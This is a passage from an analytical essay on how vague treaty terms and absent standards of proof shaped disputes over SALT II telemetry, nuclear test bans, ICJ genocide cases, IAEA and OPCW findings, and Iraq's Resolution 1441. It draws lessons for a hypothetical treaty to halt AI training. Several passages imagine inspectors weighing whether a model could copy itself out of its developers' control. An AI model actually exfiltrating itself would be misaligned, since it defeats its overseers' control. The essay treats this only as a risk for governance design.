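SALT II, the 1979 treaty produced by the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited the number of long-range missiles and bombers, restricted changes to existing missiles and allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile. To check the rules on missile design, each country intercepted the measurements that the other's missiles radioed to their engineers during test flights, such as acceleration, fuel use and the timing of warhead release. With enough of this telemetry, an intelligence agency can estimate a missile's weight and how many warheads it carries.

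The Soviet Union began to encrypt more of its telemetry during the talks. The negotiators reused the ABM Treaty's ban on "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". They added an understanding that each side could encrypt telemetry, except "whenever such denial impedes verification" of compliance with the new treaty.

The understanding did not list the measurements a country had to leave readable. A list would have made the rule much clearer, but an American list of the signals needed to monitor Soviet missiles would have revealed to Moscow what American listening posts could pick up and what they were missing. A complete ban on encryption would have avoided that problem, but the Soviet Union was not ready to accept one. The compromise allowed Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev to sign the treaty in Vienna in June 1979.

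Leaving terms open in SALT II gained the negotiators less than they had hoped. Senators who doubted that the United States could verify the treaty were already opposing it when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter then asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the treaty never entered into force, although both governments said they would observe its main limits.

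The Soviets encrypted more in the tests that followed. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that this encryption was impeding verification and violated the Soviet commitment. Soviet officials answered that they were encrypting only what the treaty allowed, and asked the Americans which information they lacked. The Americans refused to say, for the same reason that the treaty did not list the information needed for verification.

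Of the three disputes, this one most resembles what could happen under a halt treaty with no standard of proof. "Impedes" implies a threshold, but the parties had not agreed on how much interference would meet it or who would decide. They could take the question to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that the ABM Treaty had set up to discuss compliance and "ambiguous" situations, but it had no power to rule against either of them. The accuser also could not make its case without revealing its methods. A government that learned from spies that a rival's AI model was dangerous would be in much the same position.

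In 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits. The two governments settled the telemetry question in the START treaty of 1991. It required each side to broadcast the telemetry from its missile tests and to exchange recordings and the information needed to interpret them. It also banned encryption, with limited exceptions, so neither side had to prove any longer that a particular signal mattered.

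### What counts as a nuclear explosion?

In the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, states promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty defines neither term.

This matters for small experiments that weapons laboratories do in steel vessels and tunnels, not for a bomb that destroys a city. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, but not enough to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a hydronuclear experiment, a chain reaction begins but dies out quickly, sometimes after releasing less nuclear energy than a few kilograms of TNT. A hydronuclear experiment can tell designers more about a weapon, and it is extremely hard to distinguish from a subcritical one at a distance.

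Early in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the nuclear powers considered allowing very small explosions, but they wanted different limits. In August 1995 France and the United States both came out in favour of allowing none, and Britain, Russia and eventually China agreed. They did not write this principle into the treaty. It became known as "zero yield" and rules out any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. The US government later told the Senate that it had decided from the start that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. A definition would have reopened the argument about limits and required weapon states to discuss secret experiments in detail.

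The undefined ban attracted wide support, and 179 states have ratified it, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant marking the treaty's thirtieth anniversary. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of those have refused. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and opponents of ratification have often cited the missing definition. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. The major nuclear powers have relied instead on voluntary moratoriums since the 1990s.

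American accusations have grown more serious since 2019, when the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to zero yield. That is about the balance of probabilities as a standard of proof. A year later the State Department dropped the qualification and reported that Russian experiments had produced nuclear yield. Its report was more cautious about China, saying that activity at the test site and a lack of openness raised concerns. In late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both deny it.

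Trump left "test" undefined in a threat as well, when he ordered the Department of War to test American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), recorded just after the order, the hosts tried to work out what he meant. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing the weapons, and it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump wanted to resume explosions and others thought he meant missile flight tests. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

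In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test in June 2020 and of hiding its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves. China rejected the charge. The United States has since used conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, which is meant to help it recognize a real one (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

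The accusations against the two countries raise different problems. The alleged Russian experiments are violations only if "nuclear explosion" includes tiny releases of energy, so the absence of a written definition matters there. DiNanno spoke of Chinese preparations for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, which would violate the ban on anyone's reading. In that case the dispute is about evidence, and a perfect definition would not resolve it. (The treaty provides for on-site inspections if enough members of its executive council vote for them, but only once it is in force.)

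### Would exact words have cost the treaties?

The ABM Treaty probably didn't need to be ambiguous about space lasers. The American negotiators had asked whether Article V's ban on space-based and other mobile systems covered future components, and the Soviet negotiator Karpov had agreed that it did, so a few more words in the article would have recorded what both sides already accepted. A full list of forbidden technologies would have been harder to agree on, because the Americans refused to discuss them and nobody knew in 1972 which would work. The negotiators could have made the scope of the mobile ban clear and left limits on fixed lasers for later.

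The negotiators of SALT II and the test ban had less room to be precise. A list of telemetry channels would have compromised American intelligence, and the Soviet Union did not accept a general ban on encryption until the Cold War was ending. A numerical limit on test explosions would have revived the disagreement among the nuclear powers, and a non-zero limit would have angered many of the states that wanted a complete ban. The nuclear powers might have managed a short written statement that "explosion" meant any self-sustaining chain reaction, since they were all prepared to endorse the principle, but it is hard to know whether all of them would have signed it.

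A dispute over "heavy" missiles shows why a refusal to define a word can be a warning. The United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for heavy missiles in another agreement signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, but they did not agree on what made a missile heavy. The Americans proposed a dividing line of 70 cubic metres, and the Soviet delegation declined. The Americans then declared unilaterally that they would treat any missile significantly larger than the existing light ones as heavy. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, called this statement a "safeguard".

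The Soviet Union soon began to test and deploy the SS-19, which was heavier than any earlier light missile and lighter than any earlier heavy one. Some members of Congress felt that the administration had misled them. But as Koplow explains, Washington eventually acknowledged that the SS-19 was not a violation, because the Soviets had never accepted the American definition. They had declined to define the word in order to protect missiles already under development, which the Americans had known about at the time. SALT II finally included a definition that made the SS-19 the heaviest of the light missiles, so the Soviets could now agree to one without giving the missile up.

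The vagueness was probably necessary for that agreement, but it favored one side by postponing the question until that side had built what it wanted. Governments that cannot agree on how much evidence should stop an AI training run may be in a similar situation if one of them has a particular training run in mind.

### Vague words or bad relations?

Drafting was not the only cause of the trouble. The wording of the ABM Treaty did not change between 1972 and 1985, and for most of that time the United States and the Soviet Union both followed the narrow reading. Then an American president wanted to build something the treaty prohibited. Maurer explains the treaty's end similarly. By the late 1990s, supporters of American advantage thought missile defence technology was maturing, worried about small arsenals in countries such as North Korea, and no longer had a reason to wait. Better wording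 in Article V would not have changed their reasons for wanting missile defence.

The history of telemetry rules supports the same conclusion. The superpowers could not agree on a clear rule in 1979 but did in 1991, when they trusted each other more and were willing to accept inspectors. The accusations over nuclear testing have likewise grown louder as relations among the three largest nuclear powers have worsened.

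Still, while bad relations gave governments a motive to exploit a treaty's text, open terms made it easier to do so. Under a clear ban on testing space lasers, Reagan would have had to comply, persuade the Soviet Union to amend the treaty, or withdraw with six months' notice. The alleged ambiguity let him instead claim a right to test while remaining in the treaty. Similarly, the Soviet Union could encrypt its signals and say it was complying, and the United States could not refute this in public.

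Arguably, this flexibility sometimes protects a treaty. SDI's technology was not ready for serious testing in the 1980s, so the administration could assert the broad reading without acting on it, and the ABM Treaty survived for another seventeen years. If Reagan had been forced to choose between SDI and the treaty in 1985, he might have withdrawn. But Congress had to intervene to keep the tests within the old limits, and the dispute held up negotiations on cutting offensive missiles for almost four years. A halt treaty might not have that long, because if two governments spent four years disputing whether training must stop, the models in question would be obsolete before the governments finished.

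### The case for "disciplined ambiguity"

Some analysts now recommend a degree of ambiguity as the basis of nuclear arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, ended in February 2026. After it lapsed, Nelson and O'Hanlon argued in Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* that exact ceilings no longer suit a world with three major nuclear powers. China had roughly 200 warheads in 2020 and has about 600 today, and the Pentagon expects that it could have 1,000 by 2030. The United States will not accept a deal that lets China and Russia each match it, because together they would have twice as many weapons. China and Russia will not accept a combined limit below the American one, so no set of numbers satisfies all three.

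Nelson and O'Hanlon would replace binding ceilings with political benchmarks that discourage large increases but permit some growth. Governments would exchange data, declare their plans and monitor whether other countries' forces were developing roughly as declared, without verifying exact totals. The arrangement would also cover shorter-range weapons and missile defences, and include Britain and France. The aim is to reveal enough to prevent worst-case planning while keeping operational details secret. They call this approach "disciplined ambiguity" and present it as a step toward a future agreement while binding treaties are out of reach.

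This idea is more careful than leaving a difficult word undefined. It gives governments a steady supply of information for interpreting each other's behaviour, and because the benchmarks are not binding, governments can disagree about them without accusing each other of breaking the law. It should also be compared with having no agreement at all, not with a better New START.

The proposal would rely for restraint on the same governments whose mistrust made exact limits impossible, and their worst-case planners also interpret the information. If a benchmark permits some growth but not a major expansion, a hostile government can call its own increase modest and its rival's major, and no one has the authority to correct it. Data exchanges narrow the disagreement about how many missiles exist, but they don't settle how many are too many. The proposal also includes a renewed political commitment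 not to resume nuclear explosive testing. The United States, Russia and China are already trading accusations over the same undertaking, and repeating it would still leave tunnels that outsiders cannot inspect.

Even so, loose benchmarks could be useful in nuclear arms control. Missiles and submarines take years to build, so a government that sees its rival exceeding a benchmark can complain, ask for an explanation and adjust its own plans gradually. A conditional halt on AI training leaves much less time for this, because the governments have to decide on the day the evidence arrives whether the training runs stop.

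## Who supplies the standard of proof when a treaty names none?

When a treaty sets no standard of proof, the fact-finder has to supply one, because nobody can make a finding without deciding how much evidence is enough. Negotiators who choose the fact-finder therefore also choose a standard, knowingly or not. A court, a board of governments, an international secretariat and a single government have all had to make such findings, and their standards have differed widely.

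### A court

The Statute of the International Court of Justice sets no standard of proof, so the judges have had to supply one. The Court can decide a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority. The United States and China do not accept it in general, so the Court could rule on an AI halt only if they agreed to let it, for example in the treaty.

Judges began supplying a standard of proof in the Corfu Channel case. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, or that Albania had at least known about them. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) rejects the first claim. Britain's witness had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers, which left port a few days before the explosions, but not anyone laying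 them. The judges held that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" needed a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached.

Britain won on the lesser claim. Albania controlled the coast, so Britain could hardly collect direct evidence there, and the judges allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and had fired toward British cruisers that May. On a moonless night, the Court's experts sent a blacked-out motor ship, 27 metres long, past an Albanian lookout post, and observers saw it at 570 metres and heard it at 1,800. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours. From this evidence, the Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

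A government with a secret AI data centre on its territory has the same kind of control over the evidence. Under the Corfu Channel approach, another state could ask a court to draw conclusions from electricity use, chip purchases or a refusal to answer questions. But the judges held that control of the territory did not by itself shift the burden of proof, so the state that wanted a halt would still have to prove its case.

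The Court has often been less open about how much proof it requires. In 1987 and 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf, after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged an American warship. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the Court gave the United States the burden of proving that Iran had attacked first, but did not say how strong the proof had to be. Moored mines found in the same area had serial numbers matching other Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

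Rosalyn Higgins, a British judge who had voted with the majority on the result, objected to this in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (Higgins 2003). She asked what criteria the Court was using to decide whether evidence was sufficient, and found it impossible to know why the mine evidence had failed. She suspected that the judges mainly wanted to stay free to weigh evidence as they saw fit. Even if they would not set a general standard, she argued, they should have chosen one for this case and told the parties what it was. Parties that do not know the standard cannot tell how much evidence to gather or whether their case is worth bringing.

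The Court was more explicit in 2007, when it decided whether Serbia was responsible for genocide during the Bosnian war. Bosnia asked for the balance of probabilities, because the case concerned a broken treaty, not a crime. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice (2007) held, citing the Corfu Channel case, that charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive". The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, where they killed more than 7,000 men in July 1995. They were not persuaded that the mass killings elsewhere in Bosnia were carried out with genocidal intent, or that Serbia itself had committed genocide or been complicit in it.

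### Would an AI halt count as a grave charge?

This rule could apply to a halt treaty that names no standard of proof. A government that did not want to stop training would say that a finding against its model was a charge of exceptional gravity, and demand fully conclusive evidence. The judgment of the nine inspectors, who were each about 60 percent sure that a model could copy itself out, would fall far short of that standard.

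The Bosnia judgment also contains the best answer to this argument. The Court cleared Serbia of complicity because nobody had proved that its leaders knew genocide was coming while they were supplying the Bosnian Serb army. The decision to kill the men of Srebrenica came only shortly before the killings. But the Court found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of "a serious risk" of genocide, and the leaders in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of one.

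The judges still required "a high level of certainty" for this second claim, but they had to be certain only that the leaders knew, or should have known, of a serious risk. That is much easier to show than that the leaders knew genocide was about to happen. The same change of wording would help the nine inspectors. They cannot say with any great confidence that the model *can* copy itself out, but all nine could probably say, under almost any standard, that there is a *serious risk* that it can. Drafters who cannot agree on a standard of proof could therefore get part of the same effect by changing the condition, though they might then argue about what "serious" means.

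This precedent is a limited guide. The Court expressly confined its reasoning to the Genocide Convention and noted that duties to prevent harm vary from treaty to treaty. It also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, so the judges were assessing a well-known massacre after the fact. Inspectors deciding whether to call a halt would have to assess the risk before anything had gone wrong.

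The Court's emergency orders are a closer comparison. In April 1993, less than three weeks after Bosnia brought its case, the Court ordered Yugoslavia, of which Serbia was then part, to ensure that forces under its influence did not commit genocide. It did this while acknowledging that it could not yet make "definitive findings of fact". The final judgment took another fourteen years. A court can evidently order precautions on much weaker evidence than it needs to assign blame. (The order did not prevent Srebrenica.)

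The standard of proof would therefore depend largely on what else the finding did. If it paused every large training run in every country for 180 days and accused no one, a court might well treat it as a precaution. If it stopped only one country's training, or rested on a claim that the country had hidden a dangerous model, it would look more like a charge. If a court decided the charge was not grave, the parties would still not know exactly what they had to prove. In a doctoral thesis at Lund University, Bills contrasts the "conclusive" proof that the Court requires for grave allegations with the "sufficient" evidence, the term Higgins had complained about, that it asks for elsewhere. The latter standard is flexible and depends on the context.

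A familiar standard doesn't guarantee agreement either. The Court has held that judges may infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only when no other inference is reasonable. *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (Opinio Juris, 2026) described this rule as designed to make findings of genocide rare. Croatia failed to meet the standard in its case against Serbia (Martin, *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, 2026). On 19 November 2026, the Court ruled in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority. The Court had never before held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. The ruling came seven years after The Gambia brought the case, according to Becker and Trapp (2026) in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*.

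The judges split nine to six. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were also reasonable explanations. Klamberg (2026) points out in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that both camps required genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference, but they disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. A written standard would likewise settle only one of the arguments that inspectors might have about an AI model. The voting rule also matters, because nine judges out of fifteen would have fallen short of the two-thirds that the invented halt clause requires.

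### A political board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its Statute requires inspectors to report any "non-compliance" to the agency's head, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 governments, then decides whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, reports it to the UN Security Council. The Statute does not define non-compliance or set a standard of proof. The Board's members are diplomats who vote as their governments instruct.

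In 2004 the Board had two cases before it. One concerned South Korea, which disclosed that August that its scientists had secretly separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. In 2000 they had also secretly used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent, not far below weapons grade. South Korea's agreement with the IAEA required the government to report this work, and it had not done so. In November the Board's chairman expressed "serious concern" on the Board's behalf. The Board did not vote or make a finding of non-compliance.

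Iran's case began in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites. By November 2003 the IAEA's inspectors had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years, including enrichment and plutonium experiments, but they had not found proof of a weapons programme. The IAEA's Board deplored the breaches but did not call them non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and had persuaded it to suspend enrichment. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of its programme, and based the finding on the breaches inspectors had described almost two years earlier. It waited another four months before reporting Iran to the Security Council.

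| Case | First evidence | Board's decision | Votes for, against, abstaining | Time from first evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | August 2004 | "Serious concern", November 2004 | No vote | 3 months |
| Iran | August 2002 | Non-compliance, September 2005 | 22, 1, 12 | 3 years 1 month |
| Iran | August 2002 | Report to Security Council, February 2006 | 27, 3, 5 | 3 years 6 months |
| Iran | February 2019 | Non-compliance, June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | 6 years 4 months |

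The last row concerns a separate set of breaches. In February 2019 inspectors took samples at a warehouse near Tehran and later identified uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. They had similar questions about other undeclared places. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully on these questions amounted to non-compliance. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and UN sanctions on Iran returned that September through a separate procedure.

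There were good reasons to treat South Korea more leniently. The quantities were tiny, and the government had come forward itself and cooperated with the inspectors. Iran had been building an enrichment plant and had repeatedly misled them. But nothing in the Statute makes non-compliance depend on quantity or on good behaviour afterwards, and South Korea was also a close ally of several governments on the Board. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections at the time, later argued that the Board should have found South Korea in non-compliance too.

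In both cases, governments disagreed mainly about what should follow from the facts. Proof was not the main problem, since South Korea had admitted the facts and Iran had admitted many of them. Because the term was undefined, the majority could wait until a finding was useful. Waiting had some value because the threat of a finding gave the Europeans leverage over Iran. But an AI board that worked this way might withhold a finding of danger to protect a promising negotiation while the training run continued.

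Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreements, its Board can report a state if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone missing, so inspectors do not have to prove that the state took any. A halt treaty could similarly allow a finding against a government when inspectors cannot establish that a model is safe, so that the government could not avoid the finding by withholding evidence. But nobody knows how to establish that a frontier model is safe, so a strict version of this rule might stop almost all frontier training.

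### A secretariat

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons, through a conference of member states and a technical secretariat that employs the inspectors. From 2014 an OPCW mission investigated whether attacks in Syria had involved chemical weapons, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible. A joint body of the OPCW and the UN had that mandate until November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. The joint body graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient.

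In June 2018 Britain led an effort to have the OPCW's secretariat assign responsibility for chemical attacks. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast and passed by 82 to 24, or 77 percent. Russia, Syria, Iran and China were among those who voted against it. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign responsibility, and that the conference of member states was adding a power to the treaty by an ordinary vote when it should have amended the text. The procedural objection had some force, because a single state can block an amendment by voting against it at the amendment conference. Supporters replied that the conference of member states already had broad authority to promote the treaty's aims and deal with compliance.

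The decision gave the secretariat a task but no standard of proof. The new investigation team chose "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than the balance of probabilities, which UN commissions of inquiry also use. The team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had refused to cooperate, and the investigators could not visit the site. They relied on interviews, samples, munition fragments, satellite images and expert advice. Syria and Russia rejected the conclusions and questioned how the samples had reached the laboratories.

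One of the gravest charges a state can face is that it attacked its own people with nerve gas. By the logic of the Corfu Channel and Bosnia cases, the International Court of Justice would require fully conclusive evidence for such a charge. The OPCW's investigators needed only reasonable grounds. The standard of proof for a finding under an AI agreement might therefore depend less on the finding's gravity than on which institution had to make it.

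The investigators had a good defence for using a low standard. They were not a court and did not claim to convict anyone, and a low standard is normal at an early stage, when the question is whether to take a matter further. But in April 2021, without waiting for a court to rule, the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation, relying partly on the team's first report. If a halt treaty gave its inspectorate a similar role and made the halt automatic, a finding of reasonable grounds would trigger the order to stop without a vote. States that expected the inspectors to choose a low standard would probably insist on a vote or refuse to give them the job.

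The secretariat was also slow, issuing its report about three years after the attack on Ltamenah. Most of that time passed before the team could start work, because it did not exist when the attack happened and the organisation had to win the vote, find the money and hire the investigators. A halt treaty could save much of this time by setting up its inspectorate in advance.

### A single state

If a treaty has no fact-finder, or one that cannot reach a decision, each government judges the others for itself. The United States publishes its judgments in a yearly State Department report on how well other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. The law behind the report requires the government to identify compliance questions but does not specify how strong the evidence must be to call something a violation.

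In practice, compliance reports have indicated confidence through word choice. The January 1984 report to Congress that accused the Soviet Union of violating its commitment on missile telemetry also described a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, as "almost certainly" a violation of the ABM Treaty. It called some Soviet nuclear tests a "likely" violation of a 150-kiloton limit on their size.

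The first of these judgments held up, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The second did not hold up, because American analysts had overestimated the size of the explosions. They relied on seismic waves, which the rock under the Soviet test site carried better than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the measurements were consistent with Soviet compliance. The graded wording was useful because readers could see from it which charge was weaker. Congress knew how sure the government was, but the report set no standard for how sure the government had to be before the United States should retaliate or leave a treaty.

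A single state can also be right and still take years to persuade others. In July 2014 the State Department reported that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and asked for details. To protect its intelligence sources, the United States did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017. Its NATO allies formally agreed that the missile broke the treaty in December 2018, and the treaty ended the following August.

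### Yellow rain

The most disputed American accusation concerned Southeast Asia. In the late 1970s Hmong refugees from Laos said that aircraft had released a yellow substance that fell like rain, and that people then became ill and some died. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxins as weapons. The evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which a laboratory had found high levels of mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. The following year the US government attributed more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan to chemical and toxin attacks.

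Other scientists then found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. US officials suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen to help the poison reach people's lungs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues argued instead that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen had lost its protein, as it does when a bee digests it, and it came from plants that local bees visit. In 1984 they went to Thailand and were caught in a shower of yellow droppings from honeybees flying too high to see.

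British and US Army laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm the toxins. An American team that went back to interview refugees found that some of the earlier accounts were hearsay. In 1982, a group of UN experts had reported that they could not consider the allegations proved but could not disregard the circumstantial evidence. Most scientists who have studied the yellow spots accept the bee explanation. Some researchers still think attacks of some kind took place, because bee droppings do not explain every death, and the US government has never withdrawn the charge.

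The 1984 compliance report stated without qualification that the Soviet Union had violated its obligations, both by helping to use toxins in Asia and by keeping an offensive biological weapons programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. The toxin claim rested heavily on a few laboratory results that others could not reproduce. Because the government used its firmest wording for both claims, a reader could not have told that the evidence for one was so much weaker.

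No outside body could make the United States have its samples retested before accusing anyone. If a halt treaty left each party to judge the evidence for itself, a government could make the same mistake by accusing a rival after a single alarming test of its model. Unlike a leaf, a model can be copied exactly, so other laboratories could repeat the test if the developer gave them a copy.

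## What happened when the trigger itself was disputed, in Iraq and Iran?

The yellow rain accusation had no set consequence, so governments that doubted it could ignore it. In two later cases, the UN Security Council set a grave consequence for a finding before anyone had made it. In 2002 it threatened Iraq with "serious consequences" for a further breach of its duty to disarm, but didn't make clear who would decide whether a breach had occurred, or on what evidence. In 2015 it arranged for sanctions on Iran to return if a single government complained, without requiring proof.

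### The text of Resolution 1441

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998, and they left that December. By the autumn of 2002 President George W. Bush was threatening to invade. Most Americans wanted him to work through the UN, and his main ally, the British prime minister Tony Blair, needed a legal case to show a sceptical public. After eight weeks of negotiation, all fifteen members of the Council, including Syria, which strongly opposed a war, voted for Resolution 1441 on 8 November.

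The UN Security Council's *S/RES/1441 (2002)* declared Iraq already in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity to comply" under tougher inspections. Paragraph 4 set the trigger. False statements or omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration "and" a failure to cooperate fully would be a "further material breach", which would go to the Council "for assessment". Under paragraph 12, the Council would then meet at once to "consider the situation". Paragraph 13 recalled the Council's repeated warnings of "serious consequences", a phrase lawyers widely took to include armed force, according to the American Society of International Law's commentary *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*.

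In these paragraphs, the drafters did not explain whether one false statement was enough for a breach or whether Iraq also had to obstruct the inspectors. Paragraph 11 required the two chief inspectors to report any failure to comply, but paragraph 4 did not name who would report a breach. The drafters also did not specify how strong the evidence must be, whether "assessment" meant a vote, or what would follow if the members met, considered the situation and disagreed.

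When he explained his vote, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", and that a further breach would come back to the members for discussion. But he also said that any member state could report a breach, and that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop a state from enforcing the UN's demands itself. Russia, China and France said in a joint statement, which the website al-bab reproduces with *Security Council resolution 1441*, that only the chief inspectors would report a failure and that the Council would then take a position.

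### Two plausible readings

In March 2003 Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, published the case for war. The Council had authorized force against Iraq in 1990, to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region. In his view, the 1991 ceasefire terms suspended that authority without ending it, so a material breach of the terms would revive it. He argued that the Council had found such a breach in Resolution 1441 and offered Iraq one last chance, which Iraq failed to take. The best support for this argument in the text was the verb in paragraph 12. The British government said that if the members had wanted a second vote, they would have written that the Council would "decide" what to do. Several members had asked for a Council decision, but the others had not agreed.

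Opponents replied that the 1990 authorization to use force had ended with the ceasefire. They argued that the ceasefire was between Iraq and the Council, so individual states could not revive their right to fight by declaring it broken. Resolution 1441 attached no legal consequence to a material breach, and it lacked the phrase "all necessary means", which the Council normally uses to authorize war.

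Byers finds both arguments at least plausible and thinks that most governments sincerely believed their own. They had different habits of interpretation. American and British lawyers tended to resolve doubts in favour of the Council's purpose of disarming Iraq. Many others presumed that the Council had not authorized an attack on a sovereign state unless it clearly said so. Either approach can be defended, and, as with Resolution 242, no court could choose between them. Years later, Brollowski (2010) sent the official British inquiry into the war a 3,000-word submission that focused on the word "consider".

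### Four months of mixed evidence

The dispute was predictable. Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* noted that Security Council members still disagreed about which violations might justify force. Brookings' *U.N.'s Iraq Vote Sets Stage for More Friction* described a scenario in which Iraq again denied having banned weapons and the United States and Britain, but not other members, called this grounds for war.

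On 7 December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had such weapons. Twelve days later the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, announced that its omissions were a further material breach. The chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, was more equivocal in January. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) quotes Blix as saying that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well" and that the inspectors' reports "do not contend that weapons of mass destruction remain in Iraq". He also said that the reports did not exclude that possibility, and that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament.

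When the evidence is incomplete, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Iraq had once possessed chemical and biological agents that it could not account for. The American government held that Iraq had to prove it had destroyed them, so every gap in the records counted against Iraq. France wanted the inspectors to keep looking. The Security Council had told Iraq to give a full account of its programmes, which supports the American view, but that requirement did not establish how inadequate the account had to be before a war could start.

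Security Council members disagreed even when the facts were clear. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests, exceeding the 150-kilometre limit. The inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and by 7 March it had destroyed 34. Britain and the United States considered the missile a violation, while France took its destruction as evidence that inspections were working. Also on 7 March, the head of the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

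### The second resolution that never came to a vote

On 24 February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution declaring that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. Adopting it would have made the Council itself the fact-finder. According to a *Financial Times* report that Byers cites, the French ambassador in Washington had privately advised against seeking the resolution, warning that a war without one would be of hazy legality, but that if the Americans sought one and failed, "the legality would be in no doubt". France was in effect advising the Americans to rely on the ambiguity, even though it opposed the war.

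Blair kept pressing for the second resolution. On 12 March Britain circulated six tests that Iraq could pass to avoid a war, including a televised admission by Saddam Hussein and interviews with Iraqi scientists abroad. Britain was trying to supply the missing standard four months late, with troops already in the Gulf. France rejected the approach, and President Jacques Chirac had already said he would vote no "whatever the circumstances". The sponsors gave up on 17 March without a vote, and the invasion began three days later.

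Goldsmith's private advice to Blair on 7 March shows how much the silence about evidence mattered to a government that cared about the law. He said that a second resolution was the safest legal course. Without one, Britain would need "hard evidence" that Iraq had not complied, and the inspectors' views would be highly significant. He added that the Americans thought each state could judge for itself whether Iraq was in breach, but that he knew of no other government that agreed.

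A week later, Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair's private secretary replied the next day that this was the prime minister's "unequivocal view". The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation, reported in 2016 that it was unclear what specific grounds Blair had relied on. Under paragraph 4, the Council was supposed to assess the breach, but in the end Blair confirmed it himself.

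### What the ambiguity bought

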